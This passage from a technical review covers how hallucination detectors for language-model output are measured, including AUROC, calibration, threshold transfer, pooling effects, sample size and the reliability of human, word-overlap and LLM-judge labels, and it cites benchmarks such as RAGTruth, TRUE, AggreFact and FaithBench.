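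A detector's AUROC also depends on the mix of errors in the dataset. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that when a dataset has two kinds of hallucination and one set of clean texts, the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 for invented names and 0.65 for subtle changes of meaning, its overall AUROC is 0.80 when the two errors are equally common and 0.89 when four in five errors are invented names. The same detector can therefore have a higher AUROC on text from a generator that makes cruder errors.

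### Calibration and the choice of measure

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of texts with a hallucination score of 0.8 are hallucinated. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error. They sort texts into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of hallucinated texts in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more texts.

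A detector can rank claims well and still be poorly calibrated. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested methods that score each claim in a long answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. One method, based on the PageRank algorithm, was among the best at ranking claims, but its calibration error was consistently above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

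Developers can often repair calibration afterwards. Platt scaling uses labelled examples to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, applied it to a system that combines the verdicts of nine LLM prompts. On one set of news summaries, a curve fitted on other datasets reduced the calibration error from 22.8% to 5.3%. When the fitted curve rises with the score, it preserves the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

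A detector calibrated at one base rate may not be calibrated at another. Suppose a detector is calibrated at a base rate of 40% and gives a text an 80% probability of being hallucinated. At a base rate of 5%, only about 24% of texts with that score would be hallucinated, even if the texts in each class looked the same as before. The prior odds of hallucination are nearly 13 times lower, so the odds for texts with that score fall from 4:1 to about 0.3:1.

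The right measure therefore depends on what the detector is for. People who check flagged texts by hand need to know the precision at the base rate they will face. A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity as the threshold changes, and unlike the ROC curve, it shifts with the base rate. Random flagging gives a precision of 5% at a 5% base rate and 40% at a 40% base rate, so a detector with 40% precision is far better than chance on the first dataset but no better than chance on the second.

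A company that automatically blocks flagged answers needs to know the detector's sensitivity at the highest false-alarm rate it can accept. A developer who shows users a probability, or averages the scores of two detectors, needs calibrated scores. Estimating a hallucination rate requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold.

Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt requires only that a detector rank them. AUROC measures ranking, but as usually computed, it mostly compares texts from different prompts. A detector could therefore score well by recognising difficult prompts and still be unable to tell which answer to a given prompt is best. Testing a detector for this use requires comparing answers to the same prompt.

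### Do thresholds transfer to new data?

A common way to choose a threshold is to maximise balanced accuracy on labelled texts. Chandler and colleagues pointed out that earlier papers usually did this on the development split of the same dataset they tested on. The test texts were new but came from the same source as the texts used to set the threshold. A user checking a new kind of text may have no labelled texts for setting a threshold.

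The team tested five detectors on four sets of summaries, covering news, interviews and council meetings. The best threshold for each detector varied widely between datasets, even though recent systems had written all the summaries. They then tested each detector with a threshold learned from the other three datasets. The trained version of SummaC scored between 45.2% and 58.7% in balanced accuracy, and on three of the four datasets its 95% confidence interval included 50%, which is chance level. AlignScore did best of the five, scoring between 62.3% and 70.2%.

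*MiniCheck*, from the same year, includes a similar comparison on ten datasets. The table gives each detector's average balanced accuracy with the threshold fixed at the midpoint of its scale, and with the threshold tuned on each dataset's validation data.

| Detector | Fixed midpoint | Tuned per dataset | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1% | 71.3% | 9.2 points |
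| SummaC, untrained version | 67.9% | 70.4% | 2.5 points |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% | 1.8 points |
| MiniCheck, largest model | 74.7% | 75.1% | 0.4 points |

The trained version of SummaC scores higher than the untrained one with tuned thresholds, but much lower with the fixed threshold. MiniCheck's lead over the trained version also grows from 3.8 points with tuned thresholds to 12.6 with the fixed one. A paper that tunes its own detector but leaves its competitors at 0.5 could therefore report a large lead. MiniCheck gains little from tuning, which shows that thresholds can transfer well for some detectors.

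Chandler and colleagues offered three possible reasons why the best threshold moves, which they called speculative. The first is summary length, which fits the earlier arithmetic on averaged sentence scores. The second is that some datasets contain harder errors. The third, differences in base rate, is a weaker explanation because the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy depends on the scores within each class, not on how many texts each class has.

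A threshold can fail even when the detector ranks texts as well as before. Inácio and colleagues note that test results can shift between groups of patients without any loss of accuracy, so that each group needs its own threshold. Suppose the scores from the detector in the first table all fall by one standard deviation on a new dataset. Its AUROC is still 0.93, but at the old threshold its sensitivity drops from 80% to 44%, its specificity rises to 99%, and its balanced accuracy falls from 85% to 71%.

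In a more recent study, Rathmayr and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a separate language model that reads the source and the response. On RAGTruth's full test set, the default threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 within 0.006 of the best achievable at any threshold. On the responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which are hallucinated, the best version's F1 fell from 0.763 to about 0.40. The lower base rate alone could explain much of this drop, since F1 falls by a similar amount for the unchanged detector in the first table. The researchers nevertheless advise users with a different base rate to set their own threshold.

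The best protection is to label a sample of texts from the intended use and choose the threshold on those. Faujdar and Kadvani set theirs on 1,000 texts from each task and tested on another 2,000, which makes the test fair but doesn't show how well the threshold would work on a different task. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection studies, warns that training a detector on more labelled data often improves its accuracy on similar texts but makes it transfer less well to other kinds of text. It recommends that papers report how the detector was calibrated alongside its score.

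### How pooling can inflate AUROC

Researchers often calculate a single AUROC on texts combined from several generators or datasets. A detector can then get a higher AUROC by recognising where a text came from. In the following invented example, the detector identifies only the generator, so it gives the same score to every text from the same generator.

| | Hallucinated texts | Clean texts | Score for every text |
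|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 80 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Generator B | 20 | 80 | 0.3 |

Within each generator, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling gives 100 hallucinated texts and 100 clean ones, or 10,000 pairs. In 6,400 pairs, the hallucinated text comes from A and the clean one from B, so the detector ranks them correctly. It ranks 400 pairs incorrectly. The other 3,200 are ties and count as half. The pooled AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80, even though the detector can't distinguish hallucinated texts from clean ones by the same generator.

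The effect is large on real data. RAGTruth's test set has 450 responses from each of six generators. Given the hallucination rates that Rathmayr and colleagues report, a detector that scored each response only by its generator's overall rate would get a pooled AUROC of 0.72, higher than the 0.663 they measured for MiniCheck on the same responses. MiniCheck's figure is probably inflated too, since its AUROC within each of the three task types was between 0.490 and 0.605.

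Better detectors' AUROC falls less when researchers calculate it within each group. Rathmayr and colleagues' best system, which averages their classifier's score with that of a detector trained to mark unsupported passages, has a pooled AUROC of 0.924, compared with averages of 0.896 within generators and 0.901 within tasks. Most of its performance therefore doesn't come from telling the groups apart, but it would still be unfair to compare the pooled figure with another paper's result on a single generator.

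Pooling can also make a detector look worse. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) shows that the pooled curve can lie above or below the curve within groups. It tends to lie above when the groups with higher scores also have more positive cases. It can lie below when the groups have the same base rate but different score levels, because pooling then mixes scores that aren't comparable. If half the texts came from the original dataset in the threshold example and half from the one with lower scores, the pooled AUROC would be 0.91 rather than 0.93. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for such analyses, warns that a pooled curve can mislead even when the detector separates the classes equally well in every group. Reporting an AUROC for each generator and each task makes both problems visible.

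### How much test data is enough?

Splitting results by group makes the estimates less certain because each group has fewer texts. This uncertainty often depends more on the number of hallucinated texts than on the total. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the detector with a sensitivity of 80% and an AUROC of 0.93, under the same equal-variance assumption.

| Test texts | Hallucinated | Interval for sensitivity | Margin for AUROC |
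|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 65% to 90% | ±0.048 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 67% to 89% | ±0.033 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 76% to 84% | ±0.015 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 75% to 84% | ±0.015 |

A set of 1,000 texts with 400 hallucinations gives about as precise an estimate of AUROC as a set of 5,000 texts with 250. For sensitivity, 1,000 texts with 50 hallucinations give an estimate only slightly more precise than 100 texts with 40.

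Published intervals show the same pattern. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their best system on two sets of 450 responses. Its 95% interval was 0.807 to 0.930 on GPT-4's responses, 42 of which are hallucinated, and 0.906 to 0.953 on Mistral 7B's responses, about 250 of which are hallucinated. Faujdar and Kadvani's sets of 2,000 texts, with the two classes nearly equal in size, gave margins of 0.015 to 0.026.

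A small test set can also make a useful detector look no better than chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that none of their 22 methods did significantly better than chance on RAGTruth, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. But they tested on only a fifth of a 500-response sample, or about 31 hallucinated responses and 69 clean ones. The margin of error around chance is then roughly 0.12, so they could easily have missed a weak but useful detector. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on the full test set with their classifier alone, and sampling error can't explain that gap. They trained the classifier on 15,090 responses, compared with about 400 in the other study, which may account for part of the difference.

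To compare two detectors, it is better to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores on the same texts. Researchers usually do this with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of random samples from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. On summaries, Faujdar and Kadvani's best method had an AUROC of 0.574 and the runner-up 0.567, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.009 to 0.022. That range includes zero, so the data don't show which method is better. On question answering, the difference was 0.052, with an interval of 0.032 to 0.073, so the leading method is probably better.

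These intervals don't account for trying many detectors and reporting the best one. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on the same test set. To estimate how much this selection inflates the scores, they picked the best of 84 configurations on random halves of the data and tested it on the other half. The estimated inflation was only 0.002 for AUROC and 0.007 for F1. It would probably be larger on a test set with only a few dozen hallucinations.

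## What do the labels used to score detectors measure?

Accuracy and AUROC measure how well a detector agrees with a set of labels. Those labels can come from a trained annotator, a word-matching formula or another model, and a detector can agree closely with one set and barely with another. A narrow confidence interval means that the detector's score would change little on another sample of texts, but the labels could still be wrong.

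### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who each flag 10% of texts at random will still agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator flags texts. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, by Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), two annotators independently labeled the same 300 answers and agreed on 271, or 90.3%. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.903 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.81.

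Kappa is calculated the same way for a detector, with its flags in place of one annotator's labels. Like precision, it depends on the base rate. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a kappa of 0.71 when 40% of the texts are hallucinated, but 0.39 when 5% are. A program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0 in both cases.

### Two criteria behind one label

Valjakka and colleagues studied labels for open-domain question answering, where a generator answers from its own knowledge. The usual datasets supply a short reference answer to each question. An automatic labeller compares the generator's answer with the reference and marks it as hallucinated or not, and researchers then score detectors against these marks. Depending on the labeller, the mark can follow either of two criteria. For an answer a and a reference R:

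- Reference faithfulness: a is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim c that R does not entail.
- Factual correctness: a is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim c that R contradicts, or that is specific, checkable and false.

The table applies both to the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference.

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
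|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Clean | Clean |
| "Lyon" | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | Hallucinated | Clean |

The two criteria give different labels to the last answer, which is correct and adds a true detail missing from the reference. Both criteria apply to the whole answer, so an answer with the correct capital but a false founding date fails both.

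The factual criterion still relies on the reference being right, because a true answer that contradicts a wrong reference counts as hallucinated.

To compare automatic labellers with a human, the researchers took about 100 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered all 300 questions. One annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, checking the reference first, then Wikipedia or the web if needed. They labelled 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as clean. A second annotator labelled only the 300 answers used to measure agreement.

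The table gives the range of kappa across the three generators and the total number of errors. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference.

| Labeller | Kappa with the annotator | Clean answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model, threshold 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 468 | 6 |
| NLI model, best threshold | 0.22 to 0.40 | 187 | 120 |
| ROUGE-L, cross-validated threshold | 0.35 to 0.47 | 63 | 195 |
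| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.02 to 0.31 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 0.62 to 0.78 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.69 to 0.74 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 0.71 to 0.76 | 54 | 58 |

The 11-billion-parameter NLI model takes the reference as premise and the answer as hypothesis. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged between 138 and 175 of each generator's 300 answers and missed at most three. A premise as short as "Paris" entails very little, so almost any full answer goes beyond it. The false flags therefore don't necessarily mean that the model is bad at NLI.

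The best threshold for these labels, 0.01 for every generator, raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40. The model can't use the reference to distinguish a true addition from a false one when the reference mentions neither.

### Changing only the criterion

The results for GPT-5.4 show the effect of the criterion more directly, because only the prompt changed. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 had to flag any claim that the reference didn't support, and it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. Under the factual prompt, correct details missing from the reference didn't count as hallucinations, and kappa rose from 0.02–0.31 to 0.62–0.78, depending on the generator.

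The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so the researchers tested the criterion and the format separately with GPT-5-mini. The table shows GPT-5-mini's kappa with the annotator on all 900 answers.

| | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness criterion | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual criterion | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The criterion made far more difference than the format, but the same prompt can affect models differently. Claude Opus 4.7's labels agreed well with the annotator's even under the faithfulness prompt, which suggests that it was already accepting true additions it was supposed to flag. Llama-3-8B's labels agreed less with the annotator's under the factual prompt for two of the three generators, and it missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers. It had passed a test of whether it could follow the prompt on six simple cases.

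The researchers also tested whether added details were causing the false alarms by removing those details from a set of answers and applying the faithfulness prompt again. The false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, as 45 false alarms disappeared and four new ones appeared. The added details therefore explain more than half of the false alarms in this test.

The study covers only English questions with short references and three small generators, and all 900 labels used to score the labellers come from one annotator. The generators' length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text. Agreement fell as answers grew longer. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

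The annotator applied only the factual criterion, so the NLI model counts as wrong even when it applies the faithfulness criterion correctly. Valjakka and colleagues left a comparison with human faithfulness labels to future work, and they don't claim that their NLI model represents NLI systems in general. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence of how a detector like HHEM performs on summaries, where the premise is a whole article and the aim is faithfulness.

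### Labels from word overlap

Published tests of detectors often use ROUGE-L labels. Valjakka and colleagues list four such studies, some of which count an answer as correct above a score of 0.3 and others above 0.5. The score is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, not necessarily next to each other:

ROUGE-L (F1) = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

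If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2 / (6 + 1), or 0.29. A labeller with a cut-off at 0.3 marks this correct answer as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer longer than five words scores below this cut-off.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, replaced such labels with verdicts from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, to see how detectors' scores would change. The team tested six detectors on three question-answering datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as the generators. The detectors use signs of uncertainty in the generator's word probabilities, its internal activations, or the differences between several answers to one question. None is a trained classifier. The table shows their AUROC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

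| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

The new labels changed the ranking as well as the scores. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, moved from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the generator assigned to its own words, fell from third to fifth. The paper gives perplexity's loss as 45.9%, but this is the difference divided by the new score. Relative to the old score, the loss is 31%. Because chance is 0.5, it is more informative to compare margins over chance, and perplexity lost about three-quarters of its margin.

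These are some of the largest drops in the study, but some scores rose. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, the new labels raised perplexity's score as a detector from 0.733 to 0.789 and semantic entropy's from 0.769 to 0.832. Word-overlap labels can therefore understate a detector's performance as well as overstate it.

Answer length explains part of the inflation. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, and some detectors rate them as more likely to be hallucinated. Eigenscore's correlation with length, for example, was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Such a detector can match the labels without detecting any errors. The team tested this by repeating the content of Mistral's answers, which adds no new claims. After four repetitions, AUROC under ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open.

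Length also carried some information about hallucination, since hallucinated answers tended to be longer even under the LLM judge's labels. The team gave the generators five example answers to follow, then tested baselines that use only length. For Mistral, the average length of several answers to the same question had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across the datasets. Of the five detectors compared, only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, the standard deviation of the lengths reached 0.751, ahead of Eigenscore at 0.747 but behind perplexity at 0.784. A detector that can't beat these baselines may have learned little beyond length.

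The LLM judge's labels also contain errors. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Against the human verdicts, the judge had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for ROUGE-L, but about a quarter of the judge's flags were wrong.

Some of ROUGE-L's error comes from the cut-off. Ranking by ROUGE-L score, with no cut-off, gave an AUROC against the judge's labels of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. SummaC, the sentence-by-sentence NLI method, reached only about 0.78 for each. Valjakka and colleagues found that the best ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual ones, but kappa stayed below 0.5 even with those thresholds.

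### Scoring one automatic detector with another

An LLM judge can label more accurately than ROUGE-L and still give a misleading score to a detector that makes the same mistakes as the judge, because the errors they share count as correct. In the extreme case, a judge scored against its own labels is 100% accurate, however many of those labels are wrong.

The clearest evidence comes from TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions with source documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built it in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Human annotators labelled the answers for faithfulness to the documents. A commercial language model also labelled them, and its labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time. The table shows each detector's F1 against both sets of labels.

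| Detector | Human labels | LLM-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The four detectors score almost the same on the human labels. On the LLM-made labels, the two judges appear far better than the fine-tuned model, probably because they work much like the labeller. The paper gives no score for the plain judge on the LLM-made labels, presumably because that would compare it with itself.

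The judge and the fine-tuned model both repeated the labeller's errors more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated to the labeller's. The judge with three examples agreed with the human labels on 73.8% of answers and with the LLM-made labels on 93.0%. With unrelated errors, it would have agreed with the LLM-made labels on only about 62%. If the human labels are correct, the judge repeated about 88% of the labeller's errors. The fine-tuned model repeated about 42%, compared with the 27% expected if its errors were unrelated.

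Judges from different companies may also share errors. The OpenAI and Anthropic judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues agreed with one another on the factual criterion at an average kappa of 0.78, but with the human annotator at only about 0.71. The gap doesn't prove that the judges share errors, because the annotator may have made mistakes that the judges avoided.

Trained detectors such as TrueTeacher's classifier and MiniCheck learned from labels that a language model made or checked. Scoring either detector with labels from GPT-4 or a similar model could count mistakes it learned from its training labels as correct. A small set of careful human labels would give a fairer comparison, even if the confidence intervals were wider.

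### Errors in human labels

Human labels contain errors too, especially when the source is long. The documents in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. After two rounds of training, the 18 annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

Chen and colleagues therefore collected several votes for each sentence. In the first round, two annotators labelled each sentence. If their votes didn't settle the label, the researchers added two more annotators, and then another two if necessary. For the remaining two-thirds of the data, they removed the weakest annotators and used three votes per sentence. If three annotators who are each right 77% of the time vote on a yes-or-no question and make independent errors, the majority is right about 87% of the time. The actual labels may be more accurate than that because the researchers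 removed the weakest annotators, or less accurate because several annotators can make the same mistake on a hard passage.

Because one unfaithful sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful, annotators' false alarms add up across sentences, as a detector's do across claims.

The effect of label errors on a detector's score depends on whether the detector makes the same errors. If the errors are unrelated, a detector with true accuracy a, tested on labels with error rate e, has a measured accuracy of:

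a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 10% of labels are wrong and those errors are unrelated to the detector's, a perfect detector would score 90%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%. Unrelated label errors therefore make any detector that is better than chance look less accurate than it is, while errors that the labels and the detector share make it look more accurate.

TRIVIA+ includes three more sets of deliberately noisy labels, each with 15% of the labels changed, that help separate these effects. In one, a program flips labels at random. The other two replace labels with real dissenting verdicts, taken from particular annotators in one set and chosen at random in the other. The judge with three examples was 73.8% accurate on the original labels and 65.6% accurate after random flips, close to the 66.7% that the formula predicts. It was 71.6% accurate on the set that used particular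 annotators' dissenting verdicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators dissent mostly on hard cases, where the detector makes errors in both directions that partly cancel out.

Training on noisy labels also made a detector slightly worse. The fine-tuned model's F1 on the original test labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, with little difference between kinds of noise.

Label errors may also explain some apparent weaknesses in the detectors. The detectors' F1 was between 0.50 and 0.62 on sources longer than 5,000 characters, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 on sources under 1,000. Long documents are harder for both detectors and annotators, and the scores alone don't show how much of the drop comes from detector errors and how much from label errors.

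### Are detectors better than reported?

If human labels contain many unrelated errors, published scores understate how good detectors are. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each summary, quote any hallucinated words and give a reason. Where the two models and the original label didn't all agree, two of the researchers reviewed all 41 cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

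When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. On the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's rose from 86.0% to 90.2%. The estimated gains on SummEval were smaller, at 3.8 and 2.3 percentage points, assuming the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100.

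But the procedure could only raise the two models' average score. Where both models disagreed with a label, changing it could only improve their scores. Where they disagreed with each other, one was right and the other wrong whichever label the reviewers chose. The reviewers did not check the 194 summaries in QAGS-C or the 1,358 in SummEval on which both models agreed with the original label, although the models and the label could all have been wrong about some of them.

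The reviewers also saw both models' verdicts and reasons before deciding, so they may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, and the models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes.

Across both datasets, the reviewers upheld 72 of 78 disputed flags from the models but only 28 of 63 disputed passes. This is consistent with some deference to the models, but not simple deference, because the reviewers seem to have favoured whoever claimed to have found an error. This may be because a quoted error is easy to check against the article, while confirming that a summary has no errors means checking all of it. It may also be because a plausible claim of error is hard to dismiss.

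In SummEval, a summary counts as clean only if three expert annotators all gave it full marks for consistency. The reviewers overturned that label in all 34 cases where both models flagged a clean summary. The experts may well have missed real errors, since models can catch details that tired readers overlook. But the reviewers had no previous experience with the datasets and used their own definitions of hallucination, so some of the reversals may reflect a stricter standard.

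Some of the original labels are therefore probably wrong, and the two models are probably somewhat better than their first scores suggest. How much better is uncertain, and the same may not be true of trained detectors, which the study didn't test. A detector fine-tuned on human labels could have learned the annotators' oversights, in which case correcting the labels would lower its score.

Reviewers who couldn't see the models' verdicts would provide a better test, particularly if they also checked a random sample of the cases where everyone had agreed. Comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who saw the verdicts would show how much the verdicts had influenced the second group. Researchers also need to record any help annotators get from a model. Valjakka and colleagues let their annotators use AI tools for fact-checking, though not as the only basis for a label, and didn't log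 how often the annotators consulted outside sources. Some of those human labels may therefore share errors with the model judges scored against them.

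## How well do detectors match human labels on new texts?

Developers usually test a detector on texts like the ones they built it for, so users with other kinds of text need broader evidence. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) combines 11 existing English datasets to provide it. Five contain summaries, three dialogue, two claims for fact-checking and one paraphrases. The paper converts their annotations into one faithfulness label per text.

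An NLI model with 11 billion parameters did best, with an average AUROC of 0.815. The averages leave out the two fact-checking datasets because one of the methods had been trained on them. SummaC, which compares pairs of sentences, averaged 0.814, and Q² averaged 0.807. Q² generates questions about the output, answers them from the source, and uses an NLI model to compare the two sets of answers. No other method in the main comparison averaged more than 0.722. Averaging the three best methods' scores for each text raised the average AUROC to 0.860, which suggests that they make different errors.

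These averages cover a wide range. The NLI model's AUROC was 0.894 on one set of news summaries but 0.727 on one set of dialogue responses. Some false alarms in dialogue came from chatbots' remarks about themselves. One response began "I've never heard of stamps" and went on to define philately correctly. No source can support the opening remark, and the team thought a detector shouldn't assess it. Such remarks explained the errors on 10 of the 62 dialogue responses the team examined.

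The team also read 80 texts on which all three of the best methods disagreed with the human label, and concluded that the label was wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 texts, only 10 labels were wrong. So some of the detectors' apparent failures were the annotators' mistakes. Four years later, Atasoy and colleagues re-examined two of the 11 datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval.

### Summaries from newer generators

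In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) suspected that detectors had improved on such datasets mainly by catching the obvious errors of outdated generators. They combined nine sets of annotated news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the age of the model that generated them. The oldest group comes from models that predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The newest group includes summaries from BART, PEGASUS and T5, the leading summarisers before ChatGPT.

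The table shows the balanced accuracy of four detectors on the oldest and newest groups. CNN/Daily Mail summaries are several sentences long and stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries are single sentences that reword the article heavily. QuestEval and QAFactEval, like Q², generate and answer questions.

| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail, oldest | CNN/Daily Mail, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
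|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| SummaC, untrained version | 76.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, every detector did worse on summaries from the newest generators, and QAFactEval fell from first place to last. On XSum, where most scores were low from the start, there was no such decline, and three of the four detectors did slightly better on the newest group.

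A pooled score hides the decline because about 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries come from the oldest generators. Averaging QAFactEval's scores, weighted by the number of summaries in each group, gives about 76%. A user who relied on that figure when checking a T5 summary would overestimate QAFactEval's performance by 14 points.

The choice of threshold also affected the ranking. In the table, each detector has a separate threshold for each dataset and generator group. When Tang and colleagues used only one threshold per detector on the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the trained version of SummaC fell to 61.0% and QuestEval rose to 70.2%, the highest of any detector.

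### Seven trained detectors on four datasets

Tamber and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025, using the newest group from AggreFact and three datasets with summaries by large language models. The three datasets were RAGTruth, the part of TofuEval that covers public meetings, and FaithBench, a set of summaries chosen for their difficulty and written by ten models from 2024.

The table shows balanced accuracy when each detector scores the whole summary at once. Bespoke-MiniCheck is much larger than the related MiniCheck models described earlier. The GPT-4o results use the prompt that gave the best average of any LLM judge in the study.

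| Detector | Parameters | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | Undisclosed | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% | 62.5% |
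| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 355 million | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| AlignScore-base | 125 million | 73.8% | 57.6% | 65.6% | 51.3% | 62.1% |
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 184 million | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |

The seven trained detectors score within about seven points of each other on AggreFact, but their scores are spread over 27 points on RAGTruth, where two of them are barely better than chance. HHEM-1.0 scores one point below Bespoke-MiniCheck on AggreFact and 26 points below it on RAGTruth, so a buyer who saw only the AggreFact scores would have little reason to prefer Bespoke-MiniCheck.

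Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth's training set, which gave it an advantage on that dataset. The test summaries come from the same six generators, so its score of 64.4% isn't a result on unfamiliar text. Bespoke-MiniCheck still beat it by 15 points. Training on RAGTruth can't easily explain all of HHEM's progress, because between versions 1.0 and 2.1 its score rose by 11 points on RAGTruth and by 13 on TofuEval. But Vectara hasn't disclosed the rest of the training data, so TofuEval may have been familiar too.

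Model size helps less reliably among trained detectors than among LLM judges. TrueTeacher has a hundred times as many parameters as HHEM-2.1-Open but a lower average. Among the judges, the larger open models generally beat the smaller ones, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 averaged below 60% with both prompts that assess the whole summary.

Tamber and colleagues also split each summary into claims and flagged the summary if any claim lacked support. This raised the scores of all seven trained detectors on FaithBench by 4 to 14 points. HHEM-2.1-Open gained the most, reaching 66.7%. On TofuEval, however, splitting had mixed effects: HHEM's score fell by 8.5 points and AlignScore-base's by 14, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa's rose by 13. Splitting produces more flags, which helps a detector that misses many hallucinations but hurts one that already raises many false alarms.

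### How FaithBench selects its texts

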